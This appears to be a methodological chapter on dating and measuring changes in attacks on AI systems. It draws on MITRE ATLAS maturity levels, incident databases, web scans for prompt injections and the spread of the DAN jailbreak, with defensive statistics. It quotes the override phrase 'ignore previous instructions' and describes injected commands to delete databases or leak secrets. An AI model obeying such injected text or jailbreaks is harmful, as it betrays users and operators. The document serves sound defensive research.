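Since September 2025 each technique has also had a *maturity level*. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define the three levels by the evidence behind the technique:

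- *Feasible*: it has worked in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: it has worked on a realistic AI system in a demonstration or a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker.
- *Realized*: a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced a move to monthly releases and a filter that lets users sort the catalogue by maturity.

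Together, these changes make ATLAS a source of dated events. A team can save the data file from each release and compare each technique's level. If a technique is "demonstrated" in the June file and "realized" in the July file, MITRE accepted evidence of a real attack between those releases. The team should record both release dates, which place MITRE's decision within about a month when releases are monthly. It should also copy the date of the attack itself from the case study, since the attack may have happened much earlier.

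Memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants something in an AI agent's stored memory, may be an example. MITRE added it in September 2025 and still listed it as demonstrated in its OpenClaw report of 9 February 2026. According to an unofficial summary page called *MITRE ATLAS*, Microsoft confirmed attacks in the wild that same month. If so, the profile should record a change from demonstrated to realized, but only after someone has read Microsoft's own report and found out when the attacks began.

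The maturity field was new in September 2025, so that date does not show when techniques already marked "realized" reached that level. A single real attack is enough for the top level, and a technique that attackers abandon will presumably stay there. Image spam, for example, would still be "realized" today. MITRE suggests using maturity as a proxy for how likely an attack is in the real world, but the levels ignore frequency, which limits their use for this purpose.

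A level also applies to a technique in general, rather than to its use against a particular target. The OpenClaw report lists compromise of AI software through its supply chain as "realized", although its own example, a poisoned add-on for OpenClaw, was a demonstration by researchers. A company that runs OpenClaw can conclude that someone has used the technique in a real attack somewhere, but still has to find out whether anyone has used it to attack OpenClaw.

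ATLAS can record attacks quickly. MITRE published its OpenClaw report six days after the latest of the four cases in it. But researchers had every reason to publicise those cases, and attacks on companies that stay silent may take far longer to appear, if they ever do. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, also compared its list of attacks with ATLAS and found several missing from ATLAS, including prompt stealing and adversarial fine-tuning.

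### Forums and web scans

Public forums are good for dating when an attack was published. Colter and colleagues mention the X user Pliny the Prompter, who posts jailbreaks of the latest models and keeps a collection of them on GitHub. A post's timestamp shows when others could first copy the prompt, provided the post hasn't been edited since. It doesn't show whether anyone did, and attacks shared only in private groups don't appear on public forums.

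Web scans, which search pages for hidden instructions to language models, can find attacks that nobody has reported. They record only when the scanner visited each page, so an injection found on 1 June on a page that was clean on 1 May could have been planted at any time in between. Scans miss emails, private documents and pages behind a login, and they don't show whether any assistant obeyed the instructions.

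### What researchers got out of two databases

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) shows how much usable evidence these public sources contain. The researchers used all 26 attack scenarios that ATLAS held at the time, dating from 2016 to 2024. They extracted the phases of each attack with scripts and matched each phase to a tactic and each step to a technique. They also recorded the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and whether the attack had a specific target.

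A crawler searched the AI Incident Database for words such as "attack" and returned 254 results from 2018 to 2024. Only 18 involved a tactic or technique listed in ATLAS or ATT&CK, and removing duplicates left 12. None of the 12 was in ATLAS, so the two sources complement each other. But 95% of the results were of no use, and the search may have missed attacks described in other words.

Even the 12 should be used with care. One is Tek Fog, an app that spread political propaganda in India and hijacked inactive WhatsApp accounts. Foundjem and colleagues list the use of a pre-trained model among its techniques, but this is a guess, since they reason only that the app "may use" a language model such as GPT-2. Tek Fog targeted people and their accounts, so it would not belong in a profile of attacks on machine learning systems.

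The researchers took another 55 scenarios from research papers. They searched for articles on machine learning security, randomly sampled 300 of the 4,820 they found, and used GPT-4o to extract attack methods from the sample. The 55 scenarios brought the total to 93, which the paper calls "real-world ML attack scenarios", although 59% come from the research literature.

The study found that attacks most often targeted data collection, training, testing and inference (the stage at which a finished model answers queries). It also lists threats that ATLAS did not cover, including the theft of commercial language models through their query interfaces. Convolutional neural networks, which are often used for images, were among the most targeted models, but the study's examples of them include GPT-2, which is not one. In any case, such a ranking mainly reflects which models researchers choose to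 attack.

The 26 ATLAS scenarios, which average about three a year, are probably too few to show how attacks changed from year to year. If attacks occurred independently at a constant rate of three a year, about one year in five would have one or none, and almost as many would have five or more, so a jump from one case to five could easily be chance. Splitting the cases among the five attack classes leaves about one case per class every two years.

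A larger collection would not solve the problem, because the cases are not a random sample of attacks. ATLAS had 15 case studies in October 2021 (MITRE, 2021) and 33 in September 2025. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives a more recent total of 57. Over the same period MITRE gained partners, made it easier for outsiders to submit case studies and sped up its releases, so the number would probably have risen even if attackers had done nothing new. There is also no measure of exposure, such as the number of AI systems in use each year. The 26 scenarios are still useful as examples of how attacks unfold, and some can supply a first-used date.

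### A record for each sighting

A profile entry summarises many sightings, so the team needs a separate record for each sighting or batch of sightings. The invented record below covers the return of hidden text.

| Field | Invented record |
|---|---|
| Method in plain words | Business prose in the email's code, hidden from the recipient in a way the filter does not recognise |
| Catalogue name and version | ATLAS technique AML.T0015, evasion of a model; data file saved in March 2026 |
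| Target | The company's incoming mail filter |
| Who did it | Real attackers, unidentified; messages share one kit's header |
| Published | 20 February 2026, in the kit seller's advertisement |
| First used | On or before 2 March 2026; staff searched the mail back to 24 November 2025 |
| First detected | 9 March 2026, by a member of staff |
| First reported | 27 April 2026, by a security company |
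| Attempts and exposure | 36 attempts in 6 million incoming messages, 2–31 March |
| Original evidence | Raw messages on the company's server |
| Other accounts of the same events | The security company's article |
| Evidence grade | A |

The plain description matters because catalogue names change. The search period helps readers judge how far to trust the first-used date. If staff had searched back only to 1 March, the messages might well have started earlier. An unknown date should stay blank, because filling in the report date produces the 66-day error described above.

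The evidence grade states how well the record supports real use by attackers:

- **A**: The team holds the raw messages, logs or files and has confirmed the attack.
- **B**: The victim, a provider or an investigator describes a real attack and dates it, but the raw evidence is not available.
- **C**: The account is second-hand or anonymous, or its date is only approximate.
- **D**: No attacker was involved. The source is a research paper, exercise, competition or demonstration.

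Only grade A or B records should set a first-used date. A grade C record is a reason to search the logs. A grade D record can set the date of publication, and everything that ATLAS lists as feasible or demonstrated gets grade D. For techniques that ATLAS lists as "realized", an analyst needs to read the case study before assigning a grade.

This scale is an untested suggestion. A team can at least check that it applies the grades consistently by having two people grade the same records separately. Foundjem and colleagues had two security professionals check their labels for software flaws, and reported an agreement score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

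### Counting errors and their signs

Counts of attacks often include researchers' demonstrations. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls the four OpenClaw cases "incidents" and refers to techniques that "adversaries rely on", but the people involved in all four were researchers. Foundjem and colleagues likewise include an attack on Microsoft's Azure service by Microsoft's own red team. Signs of a demonstration are terms such as "proof of concept", a named research group and the absence of a victim. Some databases label demonstrations. PromptRiskDB, for example, tags *OpenClaw 1-Click Remote Code Execution* as "Exercise". A large number of downloads does little to rule out a demonstration, since the researchers' poisoned OpenClaw add-on was downloaded over 4,000 times within an hour.

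Later authors may repeat such counts without the details. Krawczyk and colleagues cite 89 "real-world" scenarios from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, where Foundjem and colleagues found 38. They also cite 500 attacks from a dataset named after ATLAS, almost nine times as many as ATLAS has case studies. It is unclear what those 500 records are.

A single incident can also be counted several times. In March 2026 the AI Incident Database had 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, or about four each, so a month with one much-discussed attack could look like a month with many. Typical signs of duplication are records that share a victim, file fingerprint or date, or articles that cite the same original report. The one-click attack on OpenClaw appears as a case study in ATLAS, as a copy of that case study in PromptRiskDB, and as CVE-2026-25253 in the public register of software flaws. The CVE number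 makes it easy to merge the three into one record (with grade D).

New names for old methods are harder to spot. The September 2025 release of ATLAS includes "AI Agent Tool Invocation", a technique previously called "LLM Plugin Compromise". According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK split its "Defense Evasion" tactic into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" in April 2026. An analyst counting attacks by tactic would see one tactic disappear that month and two new ones appear, even if attackers' behavior had not changed. A sudden switch on a release date may therefore reflect new labels rather than new attacks. One method can also have several names at once. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that the NIST taxonomy gives model poisoning three identifiers, depending on the type of system and the attacker's objective.

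Published counts of the techniques in MITRE ATLAS vary. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 and EC-Council gives 170. The two pages probably describe different releases, and EC-Council's figure probably includes sub-techniques, which MITRE counts separately. A team that wants to quote a total should take it from MITRE's updates page and record the version number. For the profile, whenever a name changes, the team should reread the plain descriptions and check whether the attacker is doing anything that the older records don't already describe.

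## Measuring how attacker methods change

Suppose a retailer runs a support assistant, a language model that answers customers' questions, reads web pages and can issue refunds. Some customers try jailbreaks to get refunds they aren't owed. Some of the pages it reads contain injected instructions. Now and then somebody sends it thousands of queries in order to copy the model. The team's logs for two quarters look like this (the retailer and all its figures are invented):

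| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Requests handled | 2 million | 3 million |
| Jailbreak attempts | 400 | 450 |
| Indirect prompt injections | 20 | 60 |
| Model extraction campaigns | 1 | 2 |

All three kinds of attack went up. But the assistant also handled 50% more requests, so more attacks would have reached it even if attackers had behaved as before.

### Use rate and share

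The use rate takes care of this by dividing attempts by exposure. If $n_m$ is the number of attempts by method $m$ and $E$ is the number of requests, then

$$\text{use rate} = \frac{n_m}{E} \times 1{,}000{,}000.$$

Jailbreaks fell from 200 to 150 per million requests, although the team logged more of them in total. Injections doubled from 10 to 20 per million requests. The team counts extraction campaigns per quarter instead, because one campaign can consist of thousands of requests and the number of people who want to copy the model probably doesn't depend on how many customers use it.

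A method's share of attempts is

$$\text{share} = \frac{n_m}{\sum_j n_j},$$

where the sum runs over all methods. Injections made up 4.8% of jailbreaks and injections combined in the first quarter and 11.8% in the second. (Extraction has to stay out of this sum, since a campaign and an attempt are different units.) Shares are handy when nobody knows the exposure, as with the spam archive of Guerra and colleagues, but they mix up the fortunes of different methods. If injections had stayed at 10 per million, the team would have logged 30 of them in the second quarter, and their share would still have risen to 6.3%, just because jailbreaks had become rarer.

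Exposure should be counted in whatever carries the attack, which for injections is web pages. If the assistant read one page per request in the first quarter and two in the second, it read 2 million and then 6 million pages, and it met 10 injections per million pages in both quarters. The rate per request would have doubled only because the assistant read more pages per request, since pages were no more likely to contain an injection. The rate per request still helps estimate how many injections the assistant has to withstand, so both rates are worth logging.

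The team also needs a fixed rule for what counts as one attempt. If a customer rephrases a refused request nine times, that could count as one attempt or ten, and changing the rule between quarters would hide any real trend.

### Trend or chance

To compare two quarters, divide the later rate by the earlier one:

$$R = \frac{n_2 / E_2}{n_1 / E_1}.$$

A ratio above 1 means that the method became more common. Attack counts also jump around by chance, so the ratio needs an interval. An approximate 95% interval runs from

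$$R \times e^{-1.96\,s} \quad \text{to} \quad R \times e^{1.96\,s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}.$$

This formula is standard in epidemiology, and software such as zepid calculates the ratio and $s$ this way. For injections, $s = \sqrt{1/20 + 1/60} \approx 0.26$.

| Method | First quarter | Second quarter | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 200 per million | 150 per million | 0.75 | 0.66 to 0.86 |
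| Indirect prompt injection | 10 per million | 20 per million | 2 | 1.2 to 3.3 |
| Model extraction | 1 campaign | 2 campaigns | 2 | 0.2 to 22 |

The fall in jailbreaks is fairly clear. Injections seem to have increased, but the increase could be anywhere from a fifth to more than a tripling. The extraction figures have the same ratio as the injection figures, but they fit both a steep fall and an enormous rise, so the team can conclude almost nothing from them.

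Even the interval from 0.2 to 22 is too narrow. According to *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*, this kind of approximation generally needs at least 5 or 10 events in each group. An exact method for small counts treats the total as fixed and calculates how likely each possible split between the two periods is. *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* found that this method gives wider intervals than the alternatives when cases are few, with little difference once there are about 60. For one campaign followed by two, the exact interval runs from about 0.1 to 118. The profile's trend field should therefore read "no readable trend".

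The formula also assumes that attempts arrive independently, but attacks often come in bursts. Suppose the assistant met its 20 injections on 10 pages, each read twice, and its 60 injections on 12 pages, each read five times. The interval should then reflect that the team has seen only 10 and 12 pages. *Applying the compound Poisson process model*, which deals with deaths from injury, gives an interval for events that come in groups. When the groups within each quarter are all the same size, this means using the number of groups instead of the number of attempts in the square root. The interval for injections becomes 0.86 to 4.6, so the increase could be due to chance. Jailbreaks have the same problem if a few customers account for most of the attempts.

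A team that follows many methods will also see some apparent trends that are due to chance. If it follows 40 methods and none has changed, about two will still fall outside their 95% intervals in any given comparison.

The trend that news reports on real prompt injections repeat most often is a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. It comes from Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), which doesn't give the numbers needed to measure how attackers' methods changed. Google ran the same search for familiar phrases on several versions of Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion web pages. A language model then judged the intent of each match, and people reviewed the results. Most other injections were pranks, advertising, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to keep AI systems away.

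Google doesn't say how many malicious injections it found. If the number rose from 25 to 33, the interval for the ratio would be about 0.8 to 2.2, which includes no change. If it rose from 1,000 to 1,320, the interval would be 1.2 to 1.4. Google would have needed to find roughly 90 in the first scan to distinguish the increase from chance. It's also unclear whether Google adjusted for the size of the snapshots. An increase from 2 billion to 3 billion pages would by itself raise the count by 50%.

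The malicious injections were also crude. They asked AI systems to send out data or delete files, but most seemed to come from individual site authors running experiments or pranks. A 32% rise in such a mixed set of injections is weak evidence for Google's inference that attackers are becoming more interested, though the inference may be right. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* called the rise a "sharp uptick". SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* described it as a rise in attempts, although a scan of an archive can't show how often AI systems read these pages.

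### Correcting for the detector

The retailer's logs contain only the attacks that its detector caught. Suppose the detector's recall for injections was 50% in the first quarter, and an update raised it to 80% for the second. The 20 injections logged in the first quarter then imply about 20 / 0.5 = 40 real ones, and the 60 logged in the second imply about 60 / 0.8 = 75.

| Injections | First quarter | Second quarter | Ratio |
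|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | 20 | 60 | |
| Logged per million requests | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Recall | 50% | 80% | |
| Estimated real number | 40 | 75 | |
| Estimated per million requests | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |

Most of the doubling came from the better detector. The interval for the corrected ratio is about 0.75–2.1, so the team can't tell whether injections became more common. This interval assumes the recall figures are exact. If the team estimated them by running 100 test injections through the detector each quarter, and it caught 50 and then 80, the interval widens slightly to 0.72–2.2.

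Detectors also flag harmless requests. Let $p$ be the true share of requests that contain an injection, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of harmless requests that the detector flags. The share of all requests that it flags is then

$$p^* = r p + f(1 - p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{p^* - f}{r - f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct for imperfect medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that it fails when $r = f$, because the detector is then as likely to flag a harmless request as an attack.

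Attacks are so rare that even a tiny $f$ makes a big difference. If the detector wrongly flags 5 harmless requests per million, the corrected rates are 10 per million in the first quarter and about 19 in the second, and the ratio is back up to almost 1.9. If it wrongly flags 10 per million, it is still correct on 99.999% of harmless requests, but false alarms could account for everything it logged in the first quarter. Having staff check all 80 flagged requests by hand is much safer, because $f$ is then zero and the team only has to divide by recall.

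*From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation study of disease surveillance, notes that the estimator is unbiased in large samples only if the test's accuracy stays constant. A team that updates its detector halfway through a quarter should therefore split the quarter at that date. If the retailer has kept its old traffic, the best option is to run the new detector over both quarters. That removes the jump from 50% to 80%, although recall can still drift if attackers change their wording. Google's scans have the same problem, because a search for fixed phrases would miss an attacker who switched to new ones.

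False alarms are a much bigger problem in web scans, because people write so much about prompt injection. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched web pages for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They reviewed the 31,206 matches in groups or one by one and found that only 15,387 were instructions to an AI system. The others included tutorials, documentation and news articles, so an unchecked count would have been about twice as high.

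A log of successful attacks would be similarly misleading, because success also depends on the defender. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) studied real conversations with language models and found that users' jailbreak attempts stayed stable over time while toxic answers became significantly rarer. Anyone counting only toxic answers would have wrongly concluded that users were losing interest in jailbreaking.

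### Injections, pages or hosts

Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl snapshot, covering 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is one server name, such as shop.example.com). They found 12,075 injections there, on 9,676 pages, or about 10 injections per million addresses. The other 3,312 of the 15,387 injections came from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet. The researchers asked these services only for matches, so there is no count of everything searched to divide by. Dividing all 15,387 injections by 1.2 billion would overstate the rate.

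Most injections reuse the same wording. The researchers grouped the texts by how many words they shared and got 363 templates, of which 54 account for 95% of all injections. At the other end, 144 templates appear only once. Which templates are the most common depends on what one counts. These six are from the paper's list of the ten templates found on the most pages:

| What the AI system should do | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
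|---|---|---|---|
| Return random numbers | 3,504 | 2,722 | 373 |
| Tell a story about a given topic | 1,463 | 1,463 | 2 |
| Stop with an error | 1,181 | 1,025 | 5 |
| Repeat a fixed text forever | 1,023 | 1,019 | 1,018 |
| Write an editorial about a given topic | 998 | 856 | 12 |
| Send the user to another website | 1,262 | 359 | 1 |

The story template comes second by pages, but only two hosts use it. The template that sends users elsewhere is third by injections, ninth by pages, and confined to a single host. Repeating a fixed text is fourth by pages and first by hosts. (Random numbers are certainly second by hosts, since no template outside the paper's list appears on more than 319 pages.)

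Khodayari and colleagues suggest counting hosts when the site's operator placed the injection, because one setting can put the same text on thousands of pages. On a job board, where a different person may have written each advert, pages are a useful second measure. This is sensible, but host counts can also mislead. Common Crawl supplied only 285 of the hosts with injections, so at least 733 of the 1,018 hosts with the "repeat forever" template must have come from Censys or Shodan. The paper also lists 1,022 injections on 1,017 hosts in a header called X-LLM, a line that a server sends along with a page. These are probably the same injections, since the figures are so close. One operator could have copied a single header to a thousand servers, so the template found on the most hosts may have been one person's choice.

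Shared wording by itself is weak evidence of organised attackers, because site owners can copy a text from each other or from a blog post. According to Help Net Security, the security company Forcepoint also found templates that recur across domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling, but Khodayari and colleagues say their own data don't show coordination.

The retailer needs to know how often its own assistant reads an injection, which none of the public counts measure. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains and much more common beyond rank 100,000, so an assistant that mostly reads large manufacturers' websites should encounter fewer of them than an average over the whole web suggests.

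Many of these injections also aren't attacks in the usual sense. Site operators placed 78.4% of them on their own sites, and another 20.1% were in content that others had posted on a platform, such as job adverts. Many were meant defensively. Khodayari and colleagues labelled 4,093 injections as data protection, such as telling AI systems not to train on the text, and 3,096 as bot identification, such as asking any AI that writes a job application to include a certain phrase. One injection can have both labels, so the defensive share is between 27% and 47%. The paper doesn't break down purposes by who placed the text, so the share that site operators placed for defensive reasons is unknown.

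The labels for attacks also overlap with the defensive ones. The largest category is disruption, with 8,894 injections, most of which ask for random numbers or other garbage. One of the paper's examples asks for random numbers and then sets out terms for anyone who trains a model on the site, which looks like a publisher trying to keep scrapers away. Only 157 injections contain commands, such as one to delete a database, and only 13 ask for secrets or the system's hidden instructions. The retailer's profile should therefore have separate entries for different purposes. Otherwise, an increase in publishers' notices against scraping would look like increased interest in refunds among fraudsters.

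Injections can also be common without being effective. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise 100 pages, each in four formats, and the models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. They followed it most often in plain text, a format that doesn't show that the instruction was invisible to human readers. The models had no tools in this test, so the results are weak evidence of whether an injection could make an assistant pay out a refund.

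Both web studies give minimum figures because they search text for known phrases, missing unfamiliar wording and instructions inside images. They may also have looked in different places. Google describes finding injections in the HTML of pages, while 51% of those found by Khodayari and colleagues were in headers, which a search of the HTML alone would miss. We can't infer a trend from the difference between the two studies' totals.

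### Lags

The adoption lag uses two of the four dates in a sighting record:

$$\text{adoption lag} = t_{\text{first used}} - t_{\text{published}}.$$

The lag is negative if attackers used the method before anyone described it. Uncertainty about the dates makes the lag uncertain too, so the ten-day lag for hidden text is an upper limit.

Methods that nobody has used yet also belong in the calculation. Google looked for data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025 and didn't find significant amounts of them by February 2026. For a prompt published on 1 July 2025, the lag until widespread use was therefore at least seven months. The lag until first use may have been shorter, since someone may have used the prompt once or twice. Suppose a team tracks ten published methods, of which attackers took up three after one, two and three months, and the other seven have gone unused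 for a year. Averaging only the first three gives a lag of two months, which makes attackers seem quicker to take up published methods than they are.

The spread lag measures how long a method takes to get from platform A to platform B:

$$\text{spread lag} = t_{\text{first seen on B}} - t_{\text{first seen on A}}.$$

The best data on how attacker methods change are from the early days of ChatGPT. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in open datasets. Users had marked 1,405 of the 15,140 prompts as jailbreaks. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and almost always agreed. The researchers then sorted jailbreaks with similar wording into 131 groups.

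The oldest large group of jailbreaks consists of variants of "DAN" ("do anything now"), a prompt that tells ChatGPT to play a character without rules. It first appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants began to appear on other forums or Discord 32 days later, on 9 February. On average, jailbreaks reached websites 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord. Prompts in a group called "Anarchy" took much longer to spread from Discord, reaching websites after 109 days and Reddit after 142. Users had asked each other not to post these prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

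The average lag of 23 days is not very reliable. The analysis of how prompts spread seems to cover the 11 largest groups, and two of these appeared on only one website, so at most nine groups can have a lag. If all nine do, "Anarchy" alone accounts for more than half of the total lag, and the other eight average about 12 days. The order in which prompts reached platforms also changed during the study. From September 2023, websites contributed more than 75% of new jailbreaks, and some of the later groups started there. A defender who had learned to watch Reddit for early warnings would have missed those groups.

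Some of the dates also depend on when each source was active. JailbreakChat, one of the three websites, stopped updating after May 2023, so nothing that began in June could appear there. Because the data are forum posts, Shen and colleagues measured how fast people shared jailbreaks rather than how soon anyone used them against a particular product.

### Persistence

Persistence is the time between the first and last sighting of a method:

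$$\text{persistence} = t_{\text{last seen}} - t_{\text{first seen}}.$$

To measure how attacker methods change, the team has to decide when a method has ended. In the invented spam profile, hidden text disappeared for 14 weeks and came back. Under a rule that ends a method after 13 weeks without use, the team would have recorded hidden text as ended just before it returned, then counted its return as a new method. Under a 26-week rule, the team would have counted it as one method, but would have to wait half a year before recording any method as ended.

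Methods still in use have an unknown final persistence. Leaving them out makes attackers look quicker to drop methods than they are, because the longest-lived methods are the most likely to be still going. Counting them as if they had ended today has the same effect. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics, instead uses what is known about them, namely that they have lasted at least this long. It estimates the share of methods that last longer than $t$ as

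$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of methods that ended after exactly $t_i$ weeks, and $n_i$ is the number that had lasted until then and that the team was still observing.

Suppose the retailer has tracked five jailbreak prompts. Three fell out of use after 4, 10 and 20 weeks, and two are still in use after 12 and 30 weeks.

| Weeks | Prompts still under observation | What happens | Estimated share lasting longer |
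|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | One ends | 4/5 = 80% |
| 10 | 4 | One ends | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 12 | 3 | One still in use; no later data on it | 60% |
| 20 | 2 | One ends | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| 30 | 1 | One still in use; no later data on it | 30% |

The median persistence is 20 weeks, the point at which the estimated share first drops below half. The median of the three finished prompts alone is only 10 weeks. Five prompts are far too few for a reliable estimate. The method also assumes that recent prompts will last about as long as older ones did. If attackers have started to drop prompts faster, the team should calculate separate curves for prompts first seen in different years.

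Shen and colleagues' data contain unfinished observations of this kind. Groups with fewer than nine prompts made up 91% of the total and lasted 42 days on average, while larger groups lasted 208 days. But two of the 11 largest groups were last seen on 17 and 18 December 2023, about a week before the researchers stopped collecting from Discord. Both groups may have continued well into 2024, so 208 days is probably too low. The researchers suggest that effective prompts spread further and last longer. They may be right, but part of the difference comes from how persistence is measured, since a group with one prompt posted once has a persistence of zero, and further posts can only increase it.

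Khodayari and colleagues studied the history of web injections by retrieving older Internet Archive copies of the pages that had an injection in October 2025.

| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Share of these that already had an injection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 77.3% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 65.8% |

The researchers conclude that injections are highly durable. About 1,000 pages had no copy from a year earlier, mainly because they were new or short-lived. Even if none of these had an injection at that time, the 12-month figure would fall only from 66% to 59%.

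Looking back from a single date is a more serious problem, because it misses injections that had already disappeared. Suppose 100 pages carry an injection all year, and every month another 100 pages carry one for a week. Of the year's 1,300 injections, 1,200 (92%) last only a week. But a scan on a single day finds all 100 year-long injections and, on average, only about 23 of the short ones, which suggests that most injections last a long time.

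The same paper also has some data on how long injections last. When the researchers loaded pages in January 2026 to check whether the injections were visible to people, 1,583 of the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements had gone. That is 34% in about three months, and at that pace half would be gone after five months. Some may still exist and appear only to certain visitors, although the researchers reloaded pages in a normal browser to check for this.

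The two results cover different sets of injections. The forward check leaves out headers, which an operator sets once and may never touch again, and includes job adverts, which expire. The backward figures also count pages, and the 9,676 pages from Common Crawl belong to only 285 hosts, so a few operators who left a setting alone for a year could account for a large part of the 66%. To measure persistence properly, someone would need to take all injections first seen in a given month, revisit them monthly, and report results by host as well as by page.

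## Finding out why attackers change methods

The retailer's support assistant received 25% fewer jailbreak attempts per million requests in the second quarter than in the first. This trend alone is a poor guide to what happens next, because different causes could have produced it. If customers gave up because the assistant got better at refusing, the rate will probably stay low as long as it keeps refusing. If they moved to another shop that gives refunds more readily, they could return as soon as that shop tightens its rules.

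Most attackers want money or something else of value, and changing methods takes time or money. It therefore makes sense to start with what they would spend and gain by changing.

### A game between a spammer and a filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game between two players. The filter's owner gains from every message the filter sorts correctly and loses from every mistake, most of all when the filter marks a legitimate message as spam. The spammer gains when spam gets through but loses something with every change made to it. The loss can be money or effectiveness, since a message with too many changes may no longer sell the product.

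The filter in their study is a naive Bayes classifier. It gives each word a score that depends on how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and blocks messages above a threshold. For a message $x$, let $x'$ be the cheapest altered version that gets under the threshold, let $W(x, x')$ be the cost of the alterations, and let $\Delta U_A$ be what the spammer gains by getting the message through. The spammer's best choice is to send

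$$A(x) = \begin{cases} x' & \text{if the filter would block } x \text{ and } W(x, x') < \Delta U_A, \\ x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a spam message scores 6 points over the filter's threshold. The spammer gains 20 if it gets through and loses 1 for each word added. If an innocent word lowers the score by 2 points, the spammer needs three words and adds them. If it lowers the score by only 0.25, the spammer would need 24 words and would lose more by adding them than the message would gain. A defence can therefore work by making evasion unprofitable, even if evasion remains possible.

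The filter's owner can run the same calculation backwards. For each message that would pass, the improved filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that a spammer would have turned into it:

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x \,:\, A(x) = x'} P(x \mid \text{spam}).$$

A message that barely passes the spam filter, and would fail without a few innocent words, now looks suspicious. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list.

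| What the spammer may do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the improved filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The improved filter blocked at most one legitimate message, compared with two for the ordinary filter. But the simulated spammer didn't know about the improvement and kept optimising against the old filter, so the figures in the last column show how the improved filter performs before the spammer notices the change.

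Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter take turns, and in the version with added words, the filter's score kept alternating between two values. The spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail. The filter retrains, and the words stop helping the spammer because they now occur in so much spam. The spammer drops them, the next retraining makes them signs of legitimate mail again, and the spammer goes back to them. In a temporal profile, the method would keep disappearing and returning, and the defender's own retraining would be the cause. A filter that also trained on mail from earlier rounds might break the cycle.

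The model assumes that both players know each other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter exactly. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call such perfect knowledge unrealistic and study how an attacker can learn enough about a filter to evade it. This learning takes the attacker additional effort. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, model an attacker who has to choose between adapting to the classifier and keeping the attack effective. They knew of no earlier study that considered this trade-off, although Dalvi and colleagues' alteration costs reflect at least part of it.

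### When switching pays

In Dalvi and colleagues' game, the spammer pays for alterations to each message. Attackers also have one-off costs when they change methods, such as writing new software or finding out what works. Let $N$ be the number of attempts per month, $p$ the share that succeed, $v$ the value of a success, $c$ the cost of an attempt and $S$ the one-off cost of switching. Then

$$\text{monthly earnings} = N(pv - c), \qquad \text{time to repay} = \frac{S}{\text{new earnings} - \text{old earnings}}.$$

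Suppose a group tricks the support assistants of many online shops into paying refunds. It makes 10,000 attempts a month and earns \$50 per success, and each attempt costs almost nothing. Its current method succeeds 10% of the time and earns \$50,000 a month. A new method would succeed 8% of the time, earn \$40,000 a month and cost \$20,000 to develop, so the group has no reason to switch.

The shops then install a defence that cuts the old method's success rate to 1%. The old method now earns \$5,000 a month, \$35,000 less than the new one would, so the new one would recover its development cost within the first month. If the defence had cut the success rate only to 6%, recovering that cost would have taken two months. The table lists other changes that could affect the decision.

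| What changes | Old method earns (dollars a month) | New method earns (dollars a month) | Time to repay 20,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50,000 | 40,000 | Never |
| Defence cuts the old method to 6% | 30,000 | 40,000 | 2 months |
| Defence cuts the old method to 1% | 5,000 | 40,000 | 17 days |
| New method also works on shops where a success is worth 100 dollars | 50,000 | 80,000 | 20 days |
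| Someone publishes the new method | 50,000 | 40,000 | Nothing to repay, but no reason to switch |
| Software runs the new method for 10 cents an attempt, while the old one takes 2 dollars of labour | 30,000 | 39,000 | 2.2 months |

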